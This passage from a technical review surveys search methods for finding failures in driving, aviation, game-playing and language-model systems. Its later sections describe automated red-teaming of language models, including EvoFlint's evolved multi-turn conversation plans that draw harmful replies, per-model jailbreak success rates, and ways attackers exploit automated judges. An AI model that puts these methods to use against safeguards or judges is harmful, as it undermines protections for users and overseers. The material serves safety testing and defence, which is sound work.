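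This test is more independent than most, because people wrote the test programs and each run trained against at most one of them, as its starting opponent. The language model's prior knowledge of the game explains little of the result, since programs it wrote without evolution beat only 1.7% of the human-written programs on average. One evolved program beat 80% of them, though Kumar and colleagues selected it as an example of strong performance. The rules and the simulated computer never changed, so only the opponents' strategies were new.

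*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model on environments that the model writes itself. The model writes a game or a set of simulated tools as a Python program, adds a hint, and attempts the task with and without the hint. *SPADE* estimates regret as the difference between the two average scores. In one example, the hint raised the average from 0.30 to 0.65, for a regret of 0.35. If the hint makes no difference, the task is probably either too easy or too hard. The regret estimate makes up 40% of the model's reward for designing environments. The other 60% depends on how close the success rate without the hint is to a band between 40% and 60%, a fixed difficulty limit much like POET's.

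The model also tended to repeat itself. On a diversity scale where 1 means all environments differ, its games scored 0.04 when it wrote them unaided and 0.68 when it first read documents from a large collection of human-written text. Much of the variety therefore came from the human-written text, though nobody had to design the individual environments.

Liu and colleagues tested the trained models on benchmarks built by other groups. A model with 30 billion weights averaged 58.3 on eight tests, compared with 50.2 before training and 53.0 for the better of two methods that used a fixed set of environments. It gained 6 to 18 points on four collections of reasoning puzzles, which use skills similar to those in the generated games, but only 1 to 5 points on mathematics, science and programming. In a separate tool-use experiment, the gain was 13.9 points on the benchmark most like the generated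 environments, and 5.7 and 3.6 on the other two.

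## Searching a simulator for conditions that cause failure

The methods in the last section generated environments for an agent to learn from. Failure search uses similar algorithms to vary θ until a finished system fails.

In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) distinguish three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating how probable failure is. The methods for all three treat the system as a black box, using only its behaviour under chosen conditions and not its internals. Formal proof, which could rule out failures altogether, is rarely practical for large neural networks.

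### Scoring a test by how close it came to failure

Drawing θ at random until a test fails takes a very long time if failures are rare. A guided search needs a score that ranks even the passed tests, because a result of "passed" gives it no way to choose between them. For collisions, the score is usually the miss distance, which is the smallest distance between the two vehicles (or the vehicle and the pedestrian) during the run.

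Suppose a pedestrian crosses in front of a car with automatic braking. θ contains the car's speed, the car's distance when the pedestrian starts to walk, and the walking speed. The test counts as a failure if the car comes within a metre of the pedestrian while moving. Here is a made-up start of a genetic search:

| Scenario | Origin | Car speed (km/h) | Distance at start (m) | Walking speed (m/s) | Miss distance (m) |
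|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Random | 30 | 40 | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| B | Random | 50 | 35 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| C | Random | 35 | 20 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| D | Car speed from B, rest from C | 50 | 20 | 1.6 | 0.6 |

None of the random scenarios causes a failure, but B and C come closer than A, so the search discards A and combines B and C. The resulting scenario, D, causes a failure. The search then makes small changes to D and will probably find many more failures like it.

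For more complicated requirements, engineers write a rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. An example is "at every moment, the aircraft are at least 500 feet apart horizontally or 100 feet apart vertically". A program can then calculate how far a run was from breaking the rule, and the search uses that margin as its score.

The weakness of this approach is that it can keep finding the same failure. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) points out that methods that look for individual failures tend to converge on a single one, such as the most severe. A list of 500 failures may therefore all result from the same fault.

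### Adaptive stress testing: the most likely path to failure

If a search controls the other road users, it can nearly always cause a crash, for instance by making an oncoming car swerve at the last moment. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, therefore look for the most likely path to a failure. At each time step t, their search chooses a disturbance xₜ, such as a gust of wind or another pilot's turn. A statistical model p gives the likelihood of that disturbance in the current state sₜ. The total reward for a run is

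G = Σ log p(xₜ | sₜ) + R if the run ends in failure, or
G = Σ log p(xₜ | sₜ) − d if it does not

where d is the miss distance and R is a bonus large enough to make failure the first priority. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the likelihoods, so among failing runs, the likeliest has the highest reward. For example, a run with three disturbances of probability 0.1 has a probability of 0.001. A run with two disturbances of probability 0.5 and one of 0.00001 has a probability of 0.0000025. If both end in a crash, the search prefers the first, although it contains no ordinary moment.

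This method uses a reinforcement learning algorithm, Monte Carlo tree search, rather than evolutionary search. The algorithm builds a tree of partial runs, extending the promising branches most often but sometimes trying less explored ones. It doesn't need access to the simulator's internals, because it controls the simulator only by choosing the seeds for its random number generator. Replaying the same seeds reproduces the failure exactly.

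Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They counted a near collision as a failure, meaning that two aircraft were less than 500 feet apart horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found near collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 between three. It may have missed failures in the other encounters. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, random simulation with the same computing time found no near collisions.

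The accuracy of the likelihoods depends on the model used to calculate them. In some of the failures, a pilot suddenly climbed or dived towards the other aircraft. Lee and colleagues think such manoeuvres are even rarer than their model predicts, because the simulator left out an earlier warning that real pilots get about nearby traffic.

### Making variety a second objective

A search can avoid finding the same failure repeatedly by rewarding failures that differ from those it already has. MAP-Elites, described earlier, can do this with a grid of cells. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2025) instead treats variety as a second objective alongside the probability of failure and looks for the Pareto front.

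INDAGO-Nexus extends an earlier tool called INDAGO. Both use a surrogate, a small neural network trained on logs from the agent's training to predict whether the agent will fail under given conditions. INDAGO-Nexus evolves 50 candidate tests for up to 50 generations, scoring each by its predicted probability of failure and its distance from the tests chosen so far. It then picks one candidate from the Pareto front (the best trade-offs between the two scores), adds it to the chosen tests and repeats the search. Only the chosen tests run in the simulator.

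Bartlett and colleagues compared INDAGO-Nexus with INDAGO on a parking agent, a self-driving car and a simulated humanoid, with 50 runs each. They counted the kinds of failure by grouping failing runs in which the agent moved in similar ways. INDAGO-Nexus found a median of 7 kinds for the parking agent and 5.5 for the car, while INDAGO found 5 and 3. Both found one kind for the humanoid. On the parking task, INDAGO-Nexus found more kinds of failure but fewer failures in total (10 against 14.5).

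They recommend picking the candidate at the "knee" of the front, beyond which a small gain in one objective means a large loss in the other. This clearly helped in parking, where it found about 7 kinds of failure instead of 4. For the car, picking the candidate with the highest predicted probability of failure did at least as well, with 6 kinds against 5 or 5.5. The new tool also took 18% to 67% less time to find a failure. The largest reduction was for the car, but some of the car experiments ran on a second, considerably faster computer, which may explain part of it.

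The methods so far return different things, and none of them returns a failure rate:

| Method | What the search rewards | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic search with one score | Closeness to failure | Failing settings of θ, often similar to one another |
| Adaptive stress testing | Failure first, then likelihood | The likeliest sequence of disturbances it found that leads to failure |
| Multi-objective search | Probability of failure and difference from earlier tests | A varied set of probable failures to check |

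### How often does the system fail?

To estimate a system's failure rate, testers must account for how often each condition occurs in use. A search that finds 200 failures in 4,000 tests doesn't show a failure rate of 5%, because it is designed to target conditions that cause failure. The probability of the most likely failure path isn't the failure rate either, because many less likely paths may together be far more probable.

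Suppose the robot dog falls whenever a sideways gust exceeds 4 on a scale on which gusts follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The true probability of a fall is P = 0.0000317, or about 3.2 in 100,000. With plain sampling, testers draw n gusts, simulate each and divide the number of falls by n. The typical relative error of this estimate is

√((1 − P) / (nP))

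Estimating the failure probability P with a relative error of 10% takes about 100/P runs, or roughly 3.2 million here. Most of these runs are wasted on gusts that the robot handles easily.

Importance sampling draws the gusts from a different distribution q, under which failures are common, and corrects for the change afterwards. Each failure counts not as 1 but as the ratio of its true density p(x) to its density q(x) in the sample:

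P̂ = (1/n) · Σ p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ), over the runs that fail

If q is a normal distribution centred on 4 with the same standard deviation, about half of the runs fail, and the ratio is e^(8 − 4x). Suppose the first four gusts are 3.2, 3.9, 4.3 and 4.8. The first two cause no fall, so they count as 0, and the other two count as 0.000101 and 0.0000137. The average of the four values is 0.0000287, or 2.9 in 100,000, which is close to the true value by luck. To reach a typical error of 10%, this method needs about 450 runs, roughly 7,000 times fewer than plain sampling.

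In a real simulator, nobody knows in advance where to centre q. One common approach, the cross-entropy method, draws a batch of conditions, keeps those that brought the system closest to failure, fits a new distribution to them and repeats. This is very similar to an evolution strategy. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) notes that estimating the failure probability can also accomplish the other two tasks, because the method finds failures along the way and can identify the most likely one.

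A badly chosen q can make the estimate worse than plain sampling. According to Corso and colleagues, one warning sign is that a few runs have very large ratios and dominate the sum. But this sign may not appear if q misses a whole type of failure. Suppose the robot also falls when a gust from the other side goes below −4, which doubles the true probability to 6.3 in 100,000. A distribution centred on 4 practically never produces such a gust, so the estimate will settle at 3.2 in 100,000, with an apparently small error. Finding varied failures therefore matters for estimating the failure rate too, because testers have to know about both kinds of gust to sample them.

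If plain sampling produces no failures, it still gives an upper limit on the failure rate, P. The probability of n runs in a row without a failure is (1 − P)ⁿ, which equals 5% when P is about 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after 3,000 runs without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. A more general inequality that Corso and colleagues give, which also applies when some runs fail, would only put the rate below 2.5%.

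The rule of 3/n requires independent runs, with conditions drawn as often as they occur in use, so it doesn't apply to 3,000 runs of a genetic search, which meet neither requirement. A search that finds no failures is some reassurance, but the rule can't convert that result into a failure rate. Even a million runs without a failure would put no limit on the rate of falls caused by fencing wire, because the simulator doesn't include it.

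### A collision that no controller could avoid

Suppose a search finds that the car crashes whenever another vehicle pulls in two metres ahead and brakes hard. No controller could have prevented this crash, so it doesn't reveal a fault, and its regret, as defined in the last section, is zero. If every crash gets the same score, the search will mostly return cases like this one, because they are the easiest to produce.

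Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026), in *Dynasto*, exclude such cases with a minimum safe distance. For a car that follows another in the same lane, it is

D = (v₂² − v₁²) / 2b + v₂τ + 5 metres

The speeds of the following and leading cars, in metres per second, are v₂ and v₁. Both cars are assumed to brake at b = 5 metres per second squared, and the follower reacts after τ = 0.2 seconds. The first term is the extra distance the follower needs to stop, and the second is how far it travels before it reacts. If the follower is travelling at 25 metres per second and the leader at 20, the safe distance is 22.5 + 5 + 5 = 32.5 metres. At these speeds, a collision is an invalid failure if the other vehicle pulls in 15 metres ahead, but a valid one if it pulls in 40 metres ahead. A collision is also invalid if the other vehicle brakes within the safe distance or accelerates into the tested car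 from behind.

The formula assumes that a car can brake at 5 metres per second squared. This is impossible on ice, so some collisions that count as valid under the rule would be unavoidable there. The rule can also discard real faults. If a vehicle pulls in 31 metres ahead, the rule excludes the collision, even though an alert driver might have avoided it by changing lanes.

Lee and colleagues use a different check that needs no such formula. They run two systems side by side with the same random seeds and look for encounters in which only one of them fails. If the other system avoids the collision, it was probably avoidable, though this isn't quite proof because the disturbances can differ once the two systems begin to act differently. They searched 2,700 encounters for cases in which ACAS X failed and TCAS, the older system it replaces, did not. They found 28 failing paths from 10 encounters,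 while the reverse search found 39 from 22. In some of the 28 cases, TCAS avoided the collision because it warned the pilots earlier. ACAS X waits longer in order to give fewer unnecessary alerts, so even an avoidable failure can result from a deliberate design choice.

### Dynasto: a reactive opponent and a genetic search

Dynasto first uses reinforcement learning to train an adversary that drives a second vehicle on a simulated two-lane highway. The adversary can change lanes, speed up, slow down or carry on as before, and it reacts to what the tested car does. It earns 30 points for a valid collision and a penalty for an invalid one. A genetic algorithm then varies the starting positions, speeds, headings and lanes, and replays the adversary's recorded actions from those new starting points while the tested car still reacts freely.

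The researchers tested two driving controllers, with 4,000 simulated tests per method and at least ten repetitions. Dynasto found 60% to 70% more valid failures than the same kind of adversary without the genetic search. The validity rule also mattered. An earlier adversary that earned rewards for every collision found fewer valid failures than a genetic algorithm that fixed the other vehicle's actions in advance, even though that vehicle couldn't react.

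To test whether evolution helped in the second step, Humeniuk and colleagues replaced the genetic algorithm with random starting conditions. The genetic algorithm found more failures, 31% more on average for one of the controllers. They also grouped the failures by sequence of events, such as "cuts in, brakes, collides", and about 200 distinct failures per controller fell into roughly 12 groups. The genetic algorithm found only about 10% more groups than random starting conditions did, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. With so few repetitions, the experiment could have missed a small advantage. Still, the result makes sense, because the fitness score rewarded valid collisions and near misses, not new kinds of collision.

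### Imagining a test before running it

A surrogate such as INDAGO's predicts the outcome directly from θ. *DREAMTEST* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a world model, a network that learns from the agent's training logs to predict, step by step, what the agent will do and how its surroundings will change. For each set of conditions, the world model generates several runs and calculates for every step the probability that the run ends there and the probability that this ending is a failure. *DREAMTEST* multiplies the two probabilities at each step, adds up the products for each run and averages the totals across runs. For example, if a car has a 30% chance of stopping early, with a 90% probability that this is a crash, and a 70% chance of reaching the time limit, with a 10% probability of failure, the total is 0.27 + 0.07 = 0.34.

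Xu and colleagues allowed each method 50 simulator runs and counted only failures absent from the training logs. They tested a parking agent, a humanoid and a driving agent called DonkeyCar. The table gives the average number of new failures for the best combination of surrogate and search algorithm, with ten copies of each surrogate used together.

| Task | DreamTest | Best other surrogate |
|---|---|---|
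| Parking | 14.5 | 11.2 |
| Humanoid | 21.5 | 17.6 |
| DonkeyCar | 12.2 | 6.8 |

The difference for the humanoid was not statistically significant. The robot's starting posture largely determines whether it falls, so imagining the run adds little. Imagining the run matters much more for DonkeyCar, which drives on a winding road. When Xu and colleagues used what the world model had learned but skipped the imagined runs, its score for ranking DonkeyCar failures fell from 0.393 to 0.177. A random order would score about 0.115.

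INDAGO-Nexus found 5.7 new failures on the parking task. A single copy of DreamTest, which is the fairer comparison, found 10.2.

The study exposes two problems in how researchers had evaluated such tools. First, training logs go out of date, because an agent may fail a test early in training and pass it later. When Xu and colleagues reran most of the parking tests with the finished agent, 71 recorded failures became passes, and the failure rate fell from 2.6% to 1.4%. Second, many tools start their search from recorded failures and may simply return them. On DonkeyCar, a genetic search guided by DreamTest produced 36.8 failures per run, but 33 were exact copies of failures in the log, leaving 3.8 new ones. Ranking 3,000 newly generated roads with the same surrogate and testing the top 50 produced 12.2 new failures. As with Dynasto, evolution was much better at producing more failures of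 a known kind than at finding new ones.

Once its world models are trained, DreamTest can rank 3,000 candidates in about 30 seconds. Training one world model takes 20 minutes to an hour, and the full version of DreamTest needs ten. Every proposed test still has to run in the simulator, because the surrogate's predictions don't count as failures.

### Combining cheap and accurate simulators

Testers can also save time with a simpler simulator. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of driving simulators, one accurate and one simpler. The accurate simulators model the vehicle's physics in detail, and the one in the Autoware Mini tests also models the laser sensor. The simpler simulators use simplified motion and, for Autoware Mini, give the car the true positions of obstacles. A test in the simpler simulator took between a quarter and slightly more than half as long as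 one in the accurate simulator.

The low-compute simulator and the more accurate one gave the same pass or fail result in 78.5% of tests for one driving system, Autoware Mini, and 62.3% for another, FrenetiX. Nearly all of these matching results were passes, and both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7% of all scenarios. Most disagreements were failures that the accurate simulator found and the low-compute one missed, so a tester who used only the low-compute simulator would miss most of the failures.

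SimFusion trains a classifier to predict from θ whether the two simulators will agree. During a genetic search, it sends a scenario to the faster simulator if the predicted probability of agreement is above 0.8, and to the accurate one otherwise. Sorokin and colleagues compared it with three alternatives given the same amount of time. The table shows the average number of failures per run, all confirmed in the accurate simulator.

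| Scenario | Cheap only | Accurate only | Accurate with surrogate | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | 17 | 76 | 164 | 247 |
| Vehicle cutting in | 0 | 129 | 88 | 177 |
| Highway lane change | 6 | 16 | 37 | 44 |

On average, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many failures as testing with the accurate simulator alone, with 31% fewer runs of that simulator. It found 1.6 times as many as the surrogate method. Collecting the classifier's training data took 7.4 hours for Autoware Mini. Including that time, spread over six searches, SimFusion took 62 seconds per confirmed failure, compared with 99 for the surrogate method.

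Much of SimFusion's improvement over accurate-only testing seems to come from mixing the simulators, and a smaller part from choosing well between them. Sorokin and colleagues credit the classifier for these gains, but when they replaced it with a random choice of simulator, SimFusion outperformed that version by only 17% for Autoware Mini and 22% for FrenetiX.

The pedestrian scenario also shows that the number of failures a method finds can be a misleading measure. The surrogate method found more than twice as many failures as the accurate simulator alone, but those failures covered only 11% of the groups of similar failures, compared with 60% for the accurate simulator and 94% for SimFusion.

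SimFusion also misses failures. The researchers reran a sample of scenarios that had passed in the less accurate simulator, this time using the accurate one. The failure rate was 20% for the pedestrian scenario and 16% for the lane-change scenario. This is acceptable if the aim is to find many failures quickly, but a pass in the less accurate simulator is weak evidence of safety. A "confirmed" failure is one that also occurred in the accurate simulator, and it might not occur on a real road. The researchers also did not check whether a controller could have avoided the failure, so a case where another vehicle cuts in far too close could still count.

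### The kinds of failure these searches found

Despite their different methods, the studies found failures that fall into a few broad types:

| Type | Example | System |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe sideways movement | The car changes lanes into a vehicle beside it, or pulls in too close in front of one | Highway driving controllers |
| Late or missing braking | The car does not slow down for a braking vehicle or stops too close to a pedestrian | Highway driving controllers, Autoware Mini |
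| Outdated advice | Two aircraft swap altitudes before the pilots respond, so the advised climb brings them closer together | ACAS X, TCAS |
| Conflicting coordination | Three aircraft coordinate in pairs and all receive the same instruction | ACAS X |
| Loss of balance or course | The humanoid falls, or the car leaves the road | Humanoid, DonkeyCar |

The ACAS X developers already knew about the coordination problem and were working on it. The type of failure matters to engineers because it affects the fix. More training might teach a car to brake sooner, but the aircraft needed a different way to exchange messages.

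Lee and colleagues found that near collisions rarely had a single cause. In one case, the aircraft swapped altitudes during a pilot's five-second delay, but they were also turning towards each other, which left less time to correct the mistake. A search that varies all the settings together can find such a combination, which engineers would probably miss if they varied one setting at a time.

These types describe what happened without identifying the cause. Two cars may brake too late for unrelated reasons, and Xu and colleagues caution that groups of similar behaviour are only a proxy for distinct faults. The types also depend on what each search could vary. Dynasto's highway had two vehicles and no weather or pedestrians, so the roughly 12 patterns it found for each controller are all collisions between two cars.

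## Finding and repairing weaknesses in game-playing agents and language models

Driving and flight tests vary physical conditions such as speed, distance and delay. For a game-playing agent or a language model, the difficult conditions come mainly from another party, so the search varies starting positions, opponents or prompts. Researchers have also retrained some of these systems on the failures they found and then attacked them again. The second attack shows whether the retraining prevents new kinds of failure or only the kind already found.

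### Football positions that expose TiZero

TiZero is a program that plays simulated eleven-a-side football. It trained for 45 days on a large computer cluster and beat earlier programs by a wide margin. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method called MADRID and uses it to search for starting positions where TiZero plays badly. MADRID stores these positions in a MAP-Elites archive, the grid of cells described earlier.

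Here θ consists of 42 numbers, the coordinates of the ball and of 20 players (the goalkeepers stay near their goals). MADRID creates a new position by adding a small random number to each coordinate of a stored one. Each cell in the archive combines one of 160 zones of the pitch, where the ball is located, with a reference team. The reference teams are 48 versions of TiZero saved during its training and three simple bots that come with the game, so the archive has 160 × 51 = 8,160 cells.

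Fitness is an estimate of regret, with the reference team in place of the best possible player:

R̂(θ) = V(reference, TiZero) − V(TiZero, TiZero)

V is the first team's average result over four short games, where scoring counts as 1, conceding as −1 and no goal as 0. Suppose the reference team scores in three games and the fourth is goalless, so V is 0.75. If TiZero takes over the same side and concedes once in four games without scoring, V is −0.25, and the estimated regret is the difference, 1. The maximum regret is 2, and the search found at least one position with a regret of 1.75.

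A nominally weaker team did better than TiZero in about 90% of the positions that MADRID found. The reference teams scored against TiZero in about 70% of the games. The estimated regret on random positions was slightly below zero, because TiZero is the better team overall.

Samvelyan and colleagues also filled the same archive with random positions instead of mutated ones. This worked about as well at first but then fell behind, so evolution helped. In the driving tests, by contrast, random starting conditions found nearly as many kinds of failure as Dynasto's genetic algorithm. One likely reason for the difference is that a football position exposes a weakness only if many coordinates fit together, which rarely happens by chance.

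The archive revealed several tactical errors:

- TiZero often passed to team-mates who were clearly offside.
- It sometimes shot into its own goal without being under pressure.
- Its defenders always sprinted and tried to block opponents instead of tackling them, so an opponent could walk past three of them and score.
- It shot from narrow angles when a few steps would have given it a better one.
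- It seldom passed to team-mates who had a better chance of scoring.

MADRID can place the players anywhere, so some of these positions may never come up in a match. The regret estimate also misses any weakness that TiZero shares with all 51 reference teams, 48 of which are earlier versions of TiZero. Samvelyan and colleagues left repairing TiZero to future work.

### Opponents that beat superhuman Go programs

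In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, and a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers first attacked it, and it plays far better than any human. It combines a neural network with a search through possible future moves, and it usually plays better when it examines more positions per move.

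In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents specifically to beat KataGo, using reinforcement learning rather than evolutionary search. The attacker, a single network, played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, not KataGo's, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. The attacker could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies but could not see the network's weights. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

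The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and trained another attacker against the patched program.

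The patch stopped the passing trick from winning any games, but the new attacker found a different weakness. It lured KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then captured the whole ring, because KataGo did not recognise the danger in time. This cyclic attack won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo when the program played without search, and 95.7% of games when it examined 4,096 positions per move. The attack still won 72% of games when the original KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

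Both attackers lose to human amateurs, so they win only by exploiting specific errors. Human experts have learned the cyclic strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs. KataGo trained against itself, and self-play does not reward a strategy that fails against ordinary good play. This left KataGo vulnerable even though Go should have been a favourable case for robustness, since an attacker can only make legal moves and KataGo's training opponent was playing to win.

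### Three attempts to repair the Go programs

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. The first came from KataGo's developer, who started a small share of the program's practice games (0.08% at first, later a few tenths of a percent) from hand-written positions containing the cyclic attack. For the second, the researchers trained KataGo in each of nine rounds until it reliably beat the latest attacker, then trained the attacker to beat the new KataGo.

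The third defence changed the architecture. KataGo's network uses convolutions, which process small areas of the board, and KataGo's developer suspected that this made large rings hard to judge. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

They then trained new attackers against each defended program:

| Defence | New attacker | Positions examined per move | Attacker's wins |
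|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 version | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 version | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-written positions, May 2024 version | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, last attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
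| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The first two defences worked well against the attacks used in their training. KataGo with the hand-written positions never lost to the original cyclic attacker, and the program from the nine rounds beat all earlier attackers in the series. But newly trained attackers beat both programs. The separately trained attacker in the table used less than 5% of the computing power used for the program it beat.

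Most of the new attacks were still cyclic but had a larger ring or a different arrangement of stones inside it. A human who understands the original attack can defend against all these variants about equally well. The programs apparently learned to handle particular shapes without learning the general idea that a ring can be captured.

In a different kind of attack, the two-stone gift, KataGo needlessly gives the attacker two stones in a sequence that relies on capturing one back, but a rule against repeating earlier board positions forbids the recapture. KataGo makes this mistake even though it trained under the rule and its network receives a marker for moves the rule forbids.

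The defences made attacks harder. The separately trained attacker won 81% of games against the program from the nine rounds when that program examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096, and further training stopped helping. By contrast, the original cyclic attacker quickly learned to beat the original KataGo even at high levels of search.

The transformer was also vulnerable, so convolutions can't be the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program only plays opponents with the same weaknesses. They suggest training instead against a varied population of strategies, the kind that quality-diversity search produces.

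### Rainbow Teaming: an archive of prompts

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone else does. People first red-teamed language models by hand, which is slow, and testers tend to try similar attacks. Rainbow Teaming, which Samvelyan presents in the thesis mentioned earlier, automates the search with MAP-Elites. Its archive is a grid of prompts, with harm category on one axis and attack style on the other.

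Each step starts with a stored prompt and a target cell. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit that cell's category and style, and the model under test replies to it. Another language model, the judge, compares this reply with the reply to the cell's current prompt. If the new reply is less safe, the new prompt replaces the current one.

Unlike the search for robot gaits, this search can target specific cells, including empty ones, because a language model can follow an instruction to change a prompt's topic or style. A prompt that works in one cell is often a good starting point for another.

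The method needs only the model's replies, and researchers can adapt it to other weaknesses by changing the judge and the axes. Samvelyan also used it to find questions that a model answers wrongly and to test for cybersecurity risks. Meta used it to evaluate and improve the safety of its Llama 3 models. Fine-tuning a model on the prompts found made the search much less successful when it was repeated.

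### EvoFlint: evolving whole conversations

A model that refuses a harmful request may still comply if the conversation approaches the same goal gradually. In *EvoFlint*, Qiao, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Reinforce Labs therefore evolve plans for whole conversations. Each phase of a plan has an aim and a maximum number of turns, and an attacking language model improvises the wording. The search also uses a language model to revise plans after reading the transcripts, combine two plans or invent a new one.

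A plan's fitness combines its success rate with the severity of the worst reply it draws, scored from 0 to 1. Including severity lets the search learn from near misses. If two plans fail in all three trials, but one draws a partly harmful reply with a severity of 0.5 and the other draws only refusals, the first plan ranks higher.

The archive has room for 15 plans in each of six categories of harm, and it does not divide the categories into fixed styles. EvoFlint turns each plan's description into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures how far the plan is from its nearest neighbours. It keeps plans that are unusual or better than their neighbours. After the run against GPT-4o, the archive held 39 plans.

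Qiao and colleagues ran five generations with 15 new plans per category and three trials per plan, or about 1,350 conversations per model. They measured success on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test collection. The table shows the percentage of requests for which each attack succeeded. It compares EvoFlint with X-Teaming, which writes new conversation plans for each request, and TAP, which repeatedly revises a single prompt after seeing the reply.

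| | GPT-4o | Qwen3-32B | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoFlint | 98.7 | 94.3 | 59.7 | 35.8 |
| X-Teaming | 62.3 | 76.1 | 17.4 | 20.2 |
| TAP | 51.6 | 19.5 | 8.8 | 3.1 |

The comparison is not entirely fair. Each method ran with its default settings, so the number of attempts differed. TAP's result in the Qwen column comes from a related model, Qwen3.5-27B, and X-Teaming had completed only 94 of the 159 requests on Claude. EvoFlint's advantage on GPT-5.4 is large enough that these problems probably don't explain all of it, but its advantage on Claude is less certain.

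EvoFlint's success rate varied widely between categories. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, it succeeded with 91% of requests about cybercrime, 9% of those about other illegal activities, and none of those about chemical and biological weapons. On GPT-5.4, the rates for the same categories were 88%, 36% and 47%. A safety team can use such a breakdown to decide where to train further. Qiao and colleagues did not retrain any of the models, so their results provide no direct evidence about repair.

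### Errors by the automated judge

The football simulator records goals automatically, but a language model's replies need a judge to decide whether they are harmful. In Mitra (2026), *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety*, the judge is a simple program that looks for typical refusal phrases. Mitra checked 50 of its decisions by hand and found about 12% of them wrong, mostly evasive replies that the program had counted as plain refusals. None of the 50 was a refusal counted as compliance, but by the rule of 3/n from the last section, that kind of error could still affect up to about 6% of replies.

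A crude judge also makes it hard for the search to tell which attacks are better. No attack on Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored above 0.4, the middle score, which the judge gives for an ambiguous reply. No attack stood out as a better parent, and the search made no progress. Mitra concludes that how a model refuses matters to an evolutionary attacker, as well as how often. However, the search might have progressed with a more precise judge.

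EvoFlint uses GPT-4o as a judge to rate each reply on a five-point scale. X-Teaming, which used the same judge, reports that GPT-4o agrees with HarmBench's classifier in 84.5% of cases and that the classifier agrees with people in 93.2%. If the two kinds of error are independent, the judge agrees with people about 80% of the time. Qiao and colleagues did not test how much their results depend on the choice of judge.

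A judge that wrongly flags harmless replies as harmful distorts results more when a search makes repeated attempts. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies, a single attack on a model that never gives a harmful reply has an apparent success rate of 2%. If the search makes 50 attempts per request and counts the request as a success when any reply is flagged, the apparent rate rises to 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. EvoFlint's result of 0% for chemical and biological weapons on Claude suggests that its judge rarely makes this mistake with clear refusals, but it may do so more often with borderline replies.

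An attacker can also exploit flaws in the judge. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, argues that a model that provides another model's training signal is especially likely to be exploited, because the second model is rewarded for outputs that the first scores highly. The same applies to a judge whose score an attacker evolves to maximise. Testers can reduce this risk by having people or a different judge check the final archive.

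### What "diverse" measures

Two reasonable measures of diversity can rank the same methods in opposite order. *Distributed Quality-Diversity Search for Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) compared RainbowPlus with ToxSearch-S. RainbowPlus is a later method with a grid like Rainbow Teaming's, while ToxSearch-S groups similar prompts into species as the search proceeds, as NEAT does with networks. Each method was run seven times, with 1,000 replies scored per run. The 50 most effective prompts from each RainbowPlus run were further apart on average, but those from ToxSearch-S formed more clusters.

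For example, suppose a cluster needs at least three similar prompts. Nine prompts that are all 0.8 apart have an average distance of 0.8 but form no clusters. Three groups of three prompts, with distances of 0.1 within groups and 0.8 between them, form three clusters but have an average distance of only 0.625. The first set covers more topics, but the second gives better evidence of three distinct weaknesses because three prompts confirm each one.

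The number of species is no better as a single measure. In *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, Shelar and Desell (2026) compared four ways of forming species, with ten runs of 2,000 prompts each. Some assign each prompt to the species whose best member it resembles. Others link prompts in chains, so two prompts that do not resemble each other end up in the same species if both resemble a third.

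The median number of species at the end of the search ranged from 2 to 89 across versions. The version with two species, one of which held nearly all the grouped prompts, tied for the highest fitness. Its median score for the best 50 prompts was 0.80, compared with 0.60 for a search without species, though results varied a lot between runs. Many of its best prompts were variations on a few starting prompts. Another version, which linked prompts by their embeddings, reached the same median score, and its 21 most successful species covered 20 topics. In all versions, the best prompts became less varied as the search went on.

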